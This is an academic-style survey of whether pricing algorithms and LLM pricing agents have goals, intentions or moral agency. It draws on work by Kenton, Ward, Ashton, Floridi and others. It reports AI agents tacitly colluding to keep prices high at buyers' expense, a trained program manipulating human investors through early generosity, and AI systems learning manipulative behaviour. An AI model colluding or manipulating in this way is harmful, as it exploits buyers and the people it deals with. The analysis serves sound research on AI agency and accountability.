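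The definition can also identify aims that are not obvious from how a system was trained. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommendation system that learns to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of its users. If the developers fitted that model to past users' behaviour, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model and therefore the system. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such a system may be influencing people in a goal-directed way, even though its reward does not refer to real people. By the same reasoning, the process that produced the trust-game programs of Dezfouli and colleagues was aimed at influencing real investors, although the programs trained only against a simulated investor.

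*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition under the name "functional agency". It also cautions that AI researchers generally set much looser conditions for agency than people apply to humans. Meeting the definition shows that a system adapts for the sake of an outcome, but doesn't show whether it experiences anything.

### How much of a goal?

Kenton's test gives a yes or no answer, while MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a score in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. For each possible level of success at a candidate goal, they find the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so as to assume as little as possible about the system. They then pick the level whose behaviour best predicts what the system does. The score is the difference between how well that behaviour predicts the system and how well pure guessing would.

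Their example is again a mouse choosing between left and right. They measure a prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the mouse's actual choice. Guessing gives each side a probability of one half, which scores ln(½), or −0.69. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction based on wanting cheese scores

0.8 × ln(0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.2) = −0.50.

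The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. The score is zero for any goal the system cannot influence. In a test with a larger grid, the score also fell as the goal became easier to reach, because reaching an easy goal is weak evidence that the system was pursuing it.

The score does not distinguish between consistently seeking profit and consistently avoiding it. Suppose Zhou's program can choose only between 0.1 and 1.0, and the student again supplies 0.1 whatever happens. The program earns 69 if it chooses 0.1 and 109 if it chooses 1.0. A program that always chose 0.1 would still get the full 0.69 for profit-directedness, because always choosing the worse option is as unlikely to be an accident as always choosing the better one. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the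 score could be given a minus sign in such cases.

Their measure can't be used to decide between the ratio and the equation, either. Any program that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so the goal of obeying its equation gets the maximum score too. To avoid this, they recommend measuring goals over outcomes rather than the system's own actions. That rules out the goal of obeying an equation but not the goal of keeping a fixed ratio between profits, which also scores very high as long as the student doesn't keep switching.

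With a language model, the investigator also has to include the instructions. A model told on Monday to raise prices and on Tuesday to lower them would look aimless to someone who recorded only its prices. Computing the score also requires running other policies in the same market. A regulator with a copy of the software and a good simulation might be able to do that, but a rival with only a list of past prices could not.

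### Many goals for the same behaviour

Observing a program in every possible situation may not reveal its reward. Suppose a firm trains a program on profit, with each round counting 0.95 times as much as the one before, and then adds bonuses and penalties to the reward. The program gains 9.5 when it moves from low prices to high ones, loses 0.5 for each further round at high prices, and loses 10 when it drops back. These additions don't change which pricing strategy is best, even though the large bonus might seem to teach the program to like high prices for their own sake.

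In fact, the additions cancel out. If the program starts at low prices, moves up and stays there for ever, it receives 9.5 and then pays 0.5 in every later round, which is worth exactly 9.5 at the start. If it drops back after one round, it pays 10 a round later, which is also worth 9.5. No plan gains or loses anything, so the best behaviour is the same as for profit alone. The general recipe is to give every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), and to add

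δ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

to each round's reward, with δ at 0.95 in this example. The technical name for this is potential shaping.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) works out which rewards fit a system's behaviour under various assumptions. If the system always takes the best action, its behaviour fits any reward that makes the same actions best. Fewer rewards fit if it makes mistakes but makes them less often when more is at stake, because the frequency of its mistakes reveals how much it values each option. Even then, potential shaping leaves the behaviour unchanged, and so does shifting reward between an action's possible results while keeping the average the same.

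The choice among these rewards doesn't matter for predicting the program in the same market, where they all lead to the same behaviour, but it does matter when the market changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that rewards which fit equally well in one environment can imply almost any behaviour in another, in situations where actions have different results. Their proof assumes that rewards may depend on the situation an action leads to. A rival's reactions are part of a pricing program's environment, so a reward inferred from its play against one seller may not help much in predicting how it would treat another.

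A second, deeper difficulty is that behaviour alone doesn't reveal a goal, because it also depends on how the goal is pursued, which may be clumsy or biased. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call this way of pursuing a goal a planner, and prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. They were writing about human preferences, but the argument applies equally to Zhou's program. Its goal could be profit, pursued very badly. It could have no goal and simply follow its equation, or it could have the goal of following the equation and always succeed. It could even have the goal of not following the equation and always choose the worst option for achieving that.

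Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule out most of these explanations by preferring simpler ones, because the silly explanations are among the simplest. They are little more than the behaviour itself with a trivial goal attached, whereas a realistic account of what someone wants and where they go wrong takes much longer to write down. Observing the system in more environments may not help either. Inferring its goal requires an assumption about the planner that we can't get from its behaviour alone.

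All the formal tests above contain such an assumption. Orseau and colleagues assume that agents make the best move except for occasional slips, and MacDermott and colleagues assume that agents behave as randomly as their level of success allows. The proofs of Kenton and colleagues require agents that always choose optimally. These are reasonable starting points, but any of the three tests could give a wrong result for a program that pursued its goal in a more unusual way. The problem is less severe for pricing software than for people, because the software's developers know how it learned and what reward it learned from, although a competitor who sees only its prices has to guess both.

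### A program that would learn again

Describing an algorithm by its goal is most useful when circumstances change and the algorithm can adapt. Suppose a Q-learner in Calvano and colleagues' market, where a unit costs 1 to make, has settled on a price of 1.78. If the cost rises to 1.80 after its developers have stopped the learning, the program will keep charging 1.78 and lose 0.02 on every sale, because its table takes in only the last round's prices, which have not changed. The description "it wants profit" gives the wrong prediction here, much as it did for Zhou's program.

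A copy that is still learning would behave the same way at first. But each loss would lower its estimate for the price it had just charged, until some other price looked better. It would end up charging more than 1.80, because only those prices still make money. We can predict this from "It wants profit" without knowing any of the 3,375 numbers in the table. The prediction is rough and doesn't include how long the change will take, which could be thousands of rounds. It also doesn't guarantee that the program will find the best price, since the trained pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined had missed a good deal of profit.

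The two copies may therefore charge identical prices for years before a rise in costs shows that only one of them responds to profit. There are many intermediate cases. For example, a programmer could give Zhou's equation the current cost as an extra input, and the program would adjust to changes in cost but still not to a student who never retaliates.

List's standard is stricter than usefulness. He holds that we have a provisional reason to believe something really has goals if we cannot explain its behaviour without them. He applies this to firms, whose behaviour economists routinely explain by treating them as agents pursuing profit, and he suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit the textbook picture of a self-interested agent better than any human being does. Zhou's program does not meet this standard, because the equation explains everything it does. The learning program is harder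 to classify. In principle, someone could also use its update formula to predict every move, but only by simulating the market round by round, and a sufficiently detailed account of a person's brain might allow the same kind of prediction. If we would still need goals to explain that person's behaviour, the update formula alone doesn't show that we can explain the program's behaviour without them.

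A firm may also retrain a frozen program whenever the firm's profits fall. The program then adapts only through the firm, as a thermostat adapts through its designers. To predict the program's response to a price cut this afternoon, a rival should try to learn its pricing rule, but the firm's goals are a better guide to what the program will charge after the next retraining.

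## Does the algorithm act intentionally?

Knowing someone's goal helps predict what they will do. Calling their action intentional is a claim about why they did it, and specifically about which of its results they acted for. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He foresees both results but intends only the payment, so the loss of the car is a side effect.

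People also intend the means to what they want, even if they would rather not use them. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) describes an English case in which a man bribed a mayor in an attempt to expose corruption. The court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official, whatever his further purpose. On this point Ashton follows the philosopher Michael Bratman, who calls this link between ends and means "means-end coherence".

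When a pricing program responds to a rival's price cut with a deeper one, the rival may well raise its price again. The program acts intentionally, in the sense that matters here, if it cuts its price in order to make the rival do so.

### A price cut worth 20

Suppose a rival has undercut the program. If the program keeps its price, the rival's price stays low, which is worth 0 to the program. If it cuts its price deeply, it loses 10 straight away, but the rival then goes back to a high price, which is worth 30, so the cut is worth 20 overall.

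Now suppose that the rival were certain to go back up whatever the program did:

| | Rival returns only after a cut | Rival returns anyway |
|---|---|---|
| **Program cuts** | 20 | 20 |
| **Program keeps its price** | 0 | 30 |

An agent that knew the rival would return anyway would keep its price and collect the full 30, since it would have no reason to give up the 10. In the original situation, then, the agent cut its price to make the rival return, so it intended that return.

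Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turn this thought experiment into a definition. Let *a* be what the agent does, *a′* an alternative, and *O* a set of results. The agent intends to affect *O* by doing *a* if

value of *a* ≤ value of *a′*, with *O* fixed as *a* would have left it,

and if no smaller set of results would be enough. The values are the agent's own, averaged over whatever it is unsure about. In the example, 20 is less than 30, so the rival's return passes.

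Requiring the smallest set excludes side effects from what the agent intends. Suppose the price cut also ruins a small third seller, whom the agent does not care about. If that seller were going to fail anyway, keeping the price would still be worth 0 and the agent would still cut, so it does not intend the ruin.

If the third seller's failure is worth 15 to the agent, cutting the price is worth 35. Guaranteeing the rival's return makes keeping the price worth only 30, so the agent would still cut. It would keep the price only if both results were guaranteed, which means that it intends both. But if the failure is worth just 5, guaranteeing the rival's return is again enough to stop the agent from cutting. The agent then welcomes the failure without intending it, because it would not give up 10 to gain 5.

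Buyers also matter in the example because they pay the 30. If they were going to pay the high price anyway, the agent would not need to cut its price, so it intends their higher payments as a means. Some buyers will give up on the product, but guaranteeing that outcome would not change the agent's choice, so under the definition it is only a side effect.

This result depends on treating the higher payments and the lost purchases as separate variables. An analyst who used a single variable, "buyers are worse off", would conclude that the agent intended both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge the problem. In one of their cases, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person intends to hit him but not to kill him. If the model only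 has a variable for his death, the person intends the death.

Ward and colleagues adopt the basic idea but find a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's further condition that the particular outcome an agent intends must be the best one it thinks possible. Suppose there is a slight chance that the rival's warehouse will burn down, which would be worth 100 to the program, and that a single variable records what happens to the rival. Under this condition, if the program cuts its price to influence the rival, it intends the fire, even though its price has no effect on fires. Ward and colleagues therefore fix outcomes only in the circumstances where the agent's choice makes the difference. They prove that, under their definition, an agent never intends a result that it believes it cannot influence.

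The cost of 10 matters in the example because a short-sighted seller would also make a price cut that was immediately profitable. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Dorner (2021) makes this point about punishment in general: a costly response makes sense only as part of a long-term strategy, whereas a profitable one may be ordinary competition. Even a costly response is weaker evidence of such a strategy with a program than with a person, because the program's estimate of what is profitable may be wrong.

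### Harm that nobody aimed at

Criminal law can hold people responsible for some results they did not aim at. As Ashton explains, English law distinguishes direct intent, which covers a person's aims and means, from oblique intent, which covers side effects that the person knows to be practically certain. The standard example is a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He would be just as happy if the passengers survived, so he does not directly intend their deaths, but English courts can still convict him of murder.

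Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, adds this category to the definition of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. An agent that intends one result also obliquely intends a side effect if either of these probabilities is above a threshold *C*, which might be 0.95:

P(side effect, given the action)

P(side effect, given the action and the intended result)

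Because oblique intent is judged on the assumption that the intended result occurs, an agent can obliquely intend a side effect that is unlikely overall. In Ashton's example, the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off, so the passengers will probably live. But if the bomber gets what he wants, they will almost certainly be dead, so he obliquely intends their deaths. Now suppose that a deep price cut brings the rival back only 40% of the time. The cut is still worth making, since 40% of 30 is more than 10. Probably no buyers will have to go without, but some certainly will if the cut works, and an agent that knows this obliquely intends that outcome.

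The agent's preferences do not appear in either probability, so Ashton thinks oblique intent may be easier to establish in practice. Leaving them out also makes the category rather wide. The bomber has to choose between planting the bomb and going shopping, so he obliquely intends not to go shopping, which Ashton admits is slightly strange.

Both probabilities are the agent's own estimates, however. An English jury can find oblique intent only if it is sure the defendant realised the harm was virtually certain. A Q-learner's table contains prices and profit estimates but does not represent buyers. Such a program cannot realise anything about buyers, so it does not obliquely intend to harm them either. The managers who installed it almost certainly know that higher prices leave some people without the product.

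Ashton also offers a looser test of direct intent. Under this test, an agent directly intends a result if it wants that result or had an alternative that it judged less likely to cause it. He argues that courts already reason this way. Someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head, for example, cannot credibly claim that he was not trying to hurt anyone. Taken literally, though, the test makes an agent directly intend every side effect that it foresees and could have made less likely, which erases the distinction between direct and oblique intent. Bob would directly intend the loss of Alice's car, because leaving the garage alone was less likely to destroy it.

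### Applying the test to a written rule

The extortion program of Zhou and colleagues has no preferences to put into the inequality. For such cases, Ward and colleagues give a version of their definition that uses only behaviour. Under this version, a system intended an outcome if it acts differently when the outcome is guaranteed. Ward and colleagues prove that this agrees with their main definition for a system that always finds the best response to any change and changes its behaviour only to gain something.

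Zhou's program fails this test because it would keep its supply low even if the student were guaranteed to do the same. In that case, a firm that had installed the program for profit would want to replace it. The intention to get the student to hold back supply therefore belongs to the firm, not the program.

A Singapore court reasoned in much this way about a different kind of trading program in *Quoine v B2C2*, a case Ashton describes. A faulty cryptocurrency exchange had let the program sell at about 250 times the going rate, and the judges had to decide whether the seller knew that the buyers were making a mistake. Because the program always gave the same output for the same input, they looked at what its programmer had known when he wrote it, nine months earlier. A finished Q-table is just as predictable, but nobody chose its numbers, so there is no comparable moment at which to ask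 what a programmer had in mind.

The result of the behavioural test depends on how the investigator guarantees the outcome. Ward and colleagues discuss programs that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. Some were trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of one of these programs, it ignored the coin and ran to the end as before, so it had not been running there to get the coin. Programs trained on levels with coins in many places collected the coin and stopped heading for the end.

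In the CoinRun test, the guaranteed outcome is already visible. A pricing rule can easily pass that kind of test. Tit-for-tat stops undercutting once its rival's price is back up, just as a thermostat stops heating once the room is warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say it is more appropriate the more a system resembles a rational agent.

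The test is harder to pass when the rival is certain to return to its earlier price but has not done so yet. A shopkeeper who reads that her competitor's sale ends on Friday can leave her own prices alone until then. Neither tit-for-tat nor Zhou's equation can use this information, because their only input is the rival's last move.

### Does a table have reasons?

For the situation in the example, a Q-learner's table would hold two numbers, 20 for cutting the price and 0 for keeping it. The 20 is the 30 gained later minus the 10 lost immediately. The table does not record that the 30 came from the rival's return, so it contains nothing an investigator could hold fixed while asking what the program would do.

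Ashton lists the capacities an agent needs before it can intend anything. The Q-learner has several of them, since it can observe prices, choose between actions and prefer some states to others. But Ashton also requires the agent to predict the results of its actions with its own causal model, and the Q-learner predicts only how much it will earn. He notes that an algorithm may never explicitly predict any result, and mentions "model-free" methods, the family that includes Q-learning, as an example.

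The same table could come from a different market. Suppose a deep cut costs 10 and attracts loyal customers worth 30, and the rival never reacts. The program would again learn a value of 20 for cutting and 0 for keeping the price. An analyst with the right causal model of each market would say the program cuts to bring back its rival in the original market and to win customers in this one. Yet the two programs are identical. If an intention is something inside the program, at least one of these descriptions must be wrong.

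One can reply that the two programs have different histories. In the original market, the entry is 20 because the rival used to come back. Ashton himself thinks that model-free methods plan implicitly, because the expected reward reflects how desirable later states are. A program that is still learning can also pass the harder version of the behavioural test. If the rival now returns every time, whether or not the program cuts its price, the estimate for keeping the price will climb from 0 towards 30. With the learning rate of 0.15 that Calvano and colleagues used, it passes 20 on the seventh try, and the program stops cutting. In the other market, the program would learn nothing from the rival's guaranteed return and would go on cutting to win customers. So the analyst's two descriptions do make different predictions, and both are correct.

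On this view, it does not matter that the analyst supplies the causal model. We also supply one for people who act on trained instinct. An experienced driver may turn off the main road every evening without thinking, and we would still say she does it to avoid traffic.

But the driver, unlike the Q-learner, can respond to news about an outcome before experiencing it. If she hears on the radio that the main road is clear today, she stays on it. The Q-learner has to keep its price seven times before its estimates favor doing so, and until then it will keep its price only when it picks a price at random. Once its developers stop the learning, it can no longer make this change. Responding to such news seems to be a large part of acting for the sake of an outcome. The driver can do it because she has some idea of how the turn-off, the traffic and her arrival time are connected.

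It seems more accurate, then, to say that the program cuts its price because doing so brought the rival back to the higher price during training. This explains how the number got into the table, and it is true even of a program that has stopped learning. Whether the training process has an aim of its own is a separate question, but a firm that chose the process to discipline its rivals would certainly have that aim.

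### Telling a language model the news

Users can give a language model new information in a sentence, and Ward and colleagues used this to test GPT-4. In one conversation, a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and the model told the user to call for emergency help and not try to treat it alone. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, the model recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, it had been trying to get the user to seek help. In another conversation, the researchers told the model to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead.

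A third test went wrong. GPT-4 translated a French text that explained how to make the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this means that the model had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have connected the text with C-4 until the user named it, or that the name shifted its priorities from being helpful to avoiding harm. Under either explanation, the added sentence was supposed to guarantee only that the user knew how to make C-4, but it also changed how the model understood or weighed the request.

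One could test a pricing agent by telling it that its rival has signed a contract to keep a high price for the next ten rounds. If the agent had been keeping its own price high only to avoid a price war, it should now undercut the rival. But it might also undercut because the sentence sounded like a hint to do so. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* describes in detail experiments in which Fish and colleagues found that small differences in wording can matter a great deal. They gave GPT-4 agents one of two instructions, both to maximise long-run profit. One ended with a warning against anything that would undermine profitability. The other included encouragement to explore and a note that undercutting the competitor can increase sales. Agents given the warning set substantially higher prices.

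*Mitigating Emergent Collusion* repeated the comparison with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, in 21 runs for each instruction. Prices ended above the Nash equilibrium in 76% of the runs with the warning and 29% of the runs with the hint about sales. Fish and colleagues showed that the agents with the warning already understood that lower prices increase sales, so the hint did not simply supply a missing fact.

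An agent with a settled intention to maximise profit should not behave differently when reminded of something it already knows. These models do, which suggests that they have no such intention, or only a weak one. But an employee who received the same two memos might also behave differently, after guessing from the emphasis what the boss wanted. The models may intend to do what their instructions seem to ask for, and pursue profit only because that is their best guess at what the instructions mean.

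### Reasons in writing

The agents in these experiments write down their reasoning and plans in every round, and their later prompts include the plans. Fish and colleagues found that most sentences about price wars in the plans treated them as something to avoid. These sentences were more common with the instruction that led to higher prices, and inserting such sentences raised prices. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion*, text about undercutting lowered prices, so what the plans say appears to affect the prices the agents set.

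However, a sentence can affect a price without being the model's reason for it. When Tran and Yu multiplied every money amount in their pricing game by ten, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, moved from prices well above the monopoly level to prices close to it, although a change of units gives a seller no reason to behave differently. The words "price war" might likewise raise prices by association alone. They express a reason only if the model would stop holding back from price cuts once there was no danger of a price war.

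*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* comes fairly close to testing this. Its agents were copies of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and their prompts told them how much weight to give the future. A pair of patient agents settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level and emphasized avoiding destructive price wars in their explanations. A pair told to consider only the current round priced competitively. Between these extremes, prices rose steadily with the weight given to the future. This is what one would expect if the patient agents avoided undercutting their rival because of how it might respond later, since an agent that considers only the current round has no reason to avoid a later price war.

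The experiment changed the goal the agents were given, but it did not rule out a future price war. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* points out that language models were probably trained on economics textbooks. An instruction to consider only the current round may simply lead them to reproduce the textbook case in which sellers compete. The paper treats the agents' written explanations as suggestive and makes no claim about the mechanism behind the prices. It adds that nobody can verify how human executives set their prices either.

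*Mitigating Emergent Collusion* gives some further evidence that profit partly guided the agents. It compared a warning from a regulator, placed in the prompt, with a scheme that reduced the agents' profits by the damages a price-fixer could expect to pay. The warning lowered prices but didn't remove all of the excess. The damages brought prices close to the Nash equilibrium and eliminated the significant difference between the two instructions. Agents that reacted only to the tone of their prompts would have had no reason to respond to damages.

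### When the action does not follow

Many plans are conditional, such as "If my rival cuts its price, I will match it," and the law has had to decide whether such plans are intentions. Ashton cites the case of an American carjacker who argued that he had not intended to kill anyone, because he would have done so only if the drivers had refused to hand over their keys. The Supreme Court rejected this defence. Likewise, a seller that really would start a price war if its rival undercut it can have that intention for years without ever acting on it.

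According to Ashton, such an intention differs from an idle thought in that it includes a commitment to act when the time comes. A program with a fixed rule arguably has this commitment, though it may lack everything else that an intention requires. A language model, by contrast, can write a clear plan and then do something else. Tran and Yu found that most agents that wrote about price wars never waged one. If a model says it will retaliate but repeatedly fails to when a rival undercuts it, its statement is poor evidence that it intended to.

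The test is different if the model wrote that it wanted to *avoid* a price war. Most of the sentences in Fish and colleagues' experiments were of this kind. An agent that writes this and never retaliates is doing what it said. To find out whether it meant what it wrote, we have to see whether it begins undercutting rivals when doing so couldn't set off a price war.

The fear of retaliation does not have to be justified. Two agents may each keep their prices high to avoid a price war that neither would start. Intention depends on what the agent believes, and Ashton notes that people can be convicted under English law of attempting the impossible. A language model could therefore intend to prevent retaliation by a rival that would never have retaliated, provided that something in the model functions as a belief about the rival.

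Instructions can also make a model's actions match its words. Tran and Yu told Qwen3-8B to hold the monopoly price and to answer any price cut with one round at the Nash price. It did so, lowering its price by 1.72 for every 1 the rival cut, and the rival lost money by cutting. The researchers supplied this plan, including the threat and when to carry it out. The model could follow it, but would have behaved the same way whether or not it cared about getting its rival to raise its price again.

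In an English murder trial that Ashton quotes, the judge told the jurors that they could not take the top off a man's head and look inside to see his intent. They had to go by what he did, what he said and the circumstances. Investigators of a language model can do more, because they can rerun it in the same situation with one sentence changed. They would learn most by changing what the model has to gain from its rival's reaction and checking whether both its price and its explanation change accordingly.

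## Could a pricing algorithm be a moral agent?

Game theorists give pricing rules names, such as "extortion", that sound like moral verdicts. To most people, extortion means getting something from someone by threatening to wrong them. A gang that charges a shopkeeper for leaving his windows intact makes him worse off whether he pays or not. By contrast, students who gave in to Zhou's program earned about 65 a round, compared with 40 under competition. It is unclear that anyone wronged them, and if no one did, there is nothing to blame the program for, at least on the students' behalf.

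### A threat or a hard offer?

Most modern work on coercion starts from a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion gives a simplified version of his conditions. By these conditions, a firm that installs the program coerces its rival if it aims to stop the rival from supplying a lot and communicates that it will respond in a way that makes supplying a lot the worse choice. The rival must also believe this and refrain from supplying a lot, partly to make the response less likely.

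A firm could easily have that aim. The program probably has no aims at all, and Kiener notes in *Coercion* that almost all theorists think only a person or a group can coerce, so the program was already a weak candidate for a coercer. Communication is harder to find, because the program only supplies a quantity each round. A student who cuts supply because smaller quantities have been more profitable is not giving in to anything the firm has said.

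If the firm published its equation and promised to keep it, however, a rival who then cut supply to 0.1 to keep the program's supply low would meet every condition on the list. A customer who pays for a holiday because the travel agent won't provide it otherwise would also meet them, more or less. Nozick therefore needs a baseline to separate threats from offers. Only a threat would leave a person who refuses worse off than that baseline.

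If a rival refuses the program's terms and supplies 3, the program also supplies 3 and the rival earns 40, the same as under ordinary competition. Relative to that baseline, the disclosed rule is an offer, though the firm would keep about 56% of the gain.

The baseline can be what one would expect to happen or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who regularly beats a slave and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does as he asks. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick held that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers.

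This gives a strange result if two sellers have been splitting the gain equally, at 69 each, and one then installs the extortion program. If the other seller measures from 69, as he would prefer, the proposal counts as a threat, because refusing it now brings him only 40. Yet a seller is hardly entitled to a partner in keeping prices high. *Coercion* (2026), a set of teaching notes on Harry Frankfurt's criticism of Nozick, gives a similar case. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer.

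Michael Gorr would always let the recipient's preferences decide whether a proposal is coercive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he accepts that if Jones disapproves of Smith watching television, Smith coerces Jones by offering to give it up for a fee. Every seller would like its competitors to hold back without being paid, so on this view competitors could hardly bargain without coercing each other.

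Alan Wertheimer's influential account uses the moral baseline and sets two conditions. The proposer must indicate that refusal will leave the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be, typically because the proposer will violate the recipient's rights. The recipient must also have no reasonable choice but to give in. The extortion rule meets neither condition, even when its equation is public, because the firm is entitled to supply 3 and a rival who refuses still earns an ordinary competitive profit.

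A harsher rule might be a threat. Zhou and colleagues capped their program's supply at 3. If the program could supply 9 whenever its rival supplied 3, the price would fall to the unit cost of 10, and each seller would earn only the extra 10 a round. This rule is a threat when judged against what normally happens, but by Wertheimer's standard it is a threat only if the rival has a right to be spared such prices. Buyers might see no reason for such a right, since they would get 12 units for their money instead of 6.

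Some philosophers think that offers can coerce too. In a case based on David Zimmerman's view, an employer offers a destitute person on an island a job that barely keeps them alive, while preventing anyone from building a boat to leave. Joel Feinberg thinks an offer can coerce even if the proposer didn't cause the person's predicament, as long as the person must either comply or suffer something unacceptable. The students weren't in such a predicament, but a shop with a rent of 50 a round would lose 10 a round under competition and make 15 by accepting the program's terms. On Feinberg's view, the firm might be coercing this shop, while on Wertheimer's it would only be making an offer.

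"Exploitation" may be a better word for what happens to the shop, since it covers cases in which the stronger party uses its bargaining position to keep most or all of the gains from dealing with the weaker one. At the setting Zhou and colleagues used, the split is close to even, so the complaint is weak. The word would better fit a program that repriced faster than its rival and took three-quarters of the gain.

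Blackmail suggests another way a disclosed rule could be wrong. Reporting a crime is legitimate, but threatening to report someone's crimes unless they enrol in a clinical trial is not. Kiener explains that some theorists object to how such threats connect the act to the demand. A firm that in effect tells its rival "hold back supply or I'll compete" also threatens a legitimate act to press for something that may not be legitimate. The main problem with this proposal is what the firm is asking for, which would harm buyers.

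### Cooperation at the buyers' expense

Buyers have little reason to care whether sellers treat each other fairly. They get about 0.2 units for their money whether the sellers split the gain evenly or the program extorts the student, and 6 if the sellers compete. A program that game theorists call generous can therefore be as bad for buyers as an extortionate one, and a seller who "defects" benefits them. In a market, "cooperative" describes how sellers treat each other and doesn't mean "good". The word may sound innocent because in a laboratory prisoner's dilemma only the experimenter pays for cooperation, whereas in a market the buyers do.

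So if a pricing program does wrong, its victims are more likely to be buyers than rivals, unless it succeeds by deceiving a rival.

### Manipulation without intention

We usually call people manipulative because of what they are trying to do, so a program with no intentions would seem unable to manipulate. But *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that AI systems can learn manipulative behaviour without their designers intending it either. In a chapter on manipulative machines, Pepp, Sterken and colleagues consider several responses and tentatively prefer changing the concept of manipulation so that it fits machines better. The other responses they consider include slightly adjusting existing theories of manipulation, and deciding that it hardly matters whether machines literally manipulate, provided that describing them this way helps us make sense of our dealings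 with them.

Simply dropping the intention requirement makes the concept of manipulation too broad. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* describes a man, Daniel, in whom another person triggers a sudden desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a former relationship. This bypasses Daniel's rational decision-making, but the other person hasn't manipulated him, presumably because the effect was accidental.

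Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* therefore argues that an influence can be non-accidental if producing it is the function of some feature, whether or not anyone intends the result. A person who shouts "Hold the door!", by contrast, affects others because he means to. The greedy trustee that Dezfouli and colleagues trained was generous early on, and the function of that generosity was to draw larger investments. On this approach, the trustee manipulated people even if it intended nothing.

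Zhou's program also has the function of influencing the student, since its designers wrote it to do that. But having that function can't be enough for manipulation, or everyone who shouted "Hold the door!" would be manipulating people. The program does not seem to mislead anyone, because a student who expects it to go on responding as it has so far is right. The trustee's investors were wrong to expect its generosity to last. Calling the trustee manipulative describes what it did to them, but leaves open whether anyone could blame it.

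### How much does moral agency require?

In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed criteria for moral agency that don't require a mind. They count a system as a moral agent if its actions can cause good or harm and it is interactive (it responds to stimuli), autonomous (it can change state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it changes state). Whether a system has these three properties depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features that an observer chooses to consider.

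A Q-learner that is still learning qualifies as a moral agent to an observer who sees only its prices. It reacts to its rival, tries random prices unprompted and revises its pricing rule, and its prices can harm buyers. A frozen copy doesn't qualify, even if it charges the same prices, because it can no longer adapt. An observer who looks at the code may conclude that neither version is adaptable, since the formula for updating the table never changes. Floridi and Sanders accept that the answer depends on the observer's level of abstraction, but a buyer might reasonably expect a more stable answer.

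They also separate accountability from responsibility. On their view, we can treat a program as a source of harm, and correct or remove it, without blaming it. Their moral agent therefore need not be able to deserve blame, so some of the disagreement with them is only about what "moral agent" means. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to show how computers differ from human moral agents. It also raises the question of whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it, which Floridi and Sanders had not explored deeply.

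Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computers are moral entities but not moral agents. Unlike a landslide, a computer system behaves as it does because people designed and deployed it for a purpose, so we should include it when we judge what they did with it. But it never freely forms an intention to act, which she considers essential to moral agency. Zhou's equation fits this description well. A trained program fits it less well, because its developers' purposes do not determine which prices it will charge. Johnson could reply that people who set up a search for profitable prices have still given the search its purpose.

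Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that a moral agent must be able to feel. She calls algorithms functional moral zombies, after the zombies of philosophy of mind, which are imaginary beings physically identical to conscious people but without experiences. On her view, understanding what it means to hurt someone requires having felt pain. An algorithm can store a ranked list of "values", but something that feels nothing cannot value anything, so it cannot act for moral reasons.

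One might object that overcharging rarely involves pain, and that someone who has never been short of money can still see why doubling the price of water after a flood is unfair. Véliz could answer that this person has felt other kinds of need and can imagine being short of money. Companies are a harder case for her, because people blame them even though a company has no feelings apart from those of its members.

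Language models have revived the dispute. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) proposes functional criteria for artificial moral agents, in the spirit of Floridi and Sanders. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies that these models have the kind of agency that responsibility requires. He argues that responsible agents make commitments and recognise their actions as their own. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and usually picks among them at random. If the same prompt leads to a price cut in one run and not in another, the difference comes only from the random draw. Keshet also holds that any meaning the model's sentences have is derived rather than intrinsic, so the sentences don't commit the model to anything.

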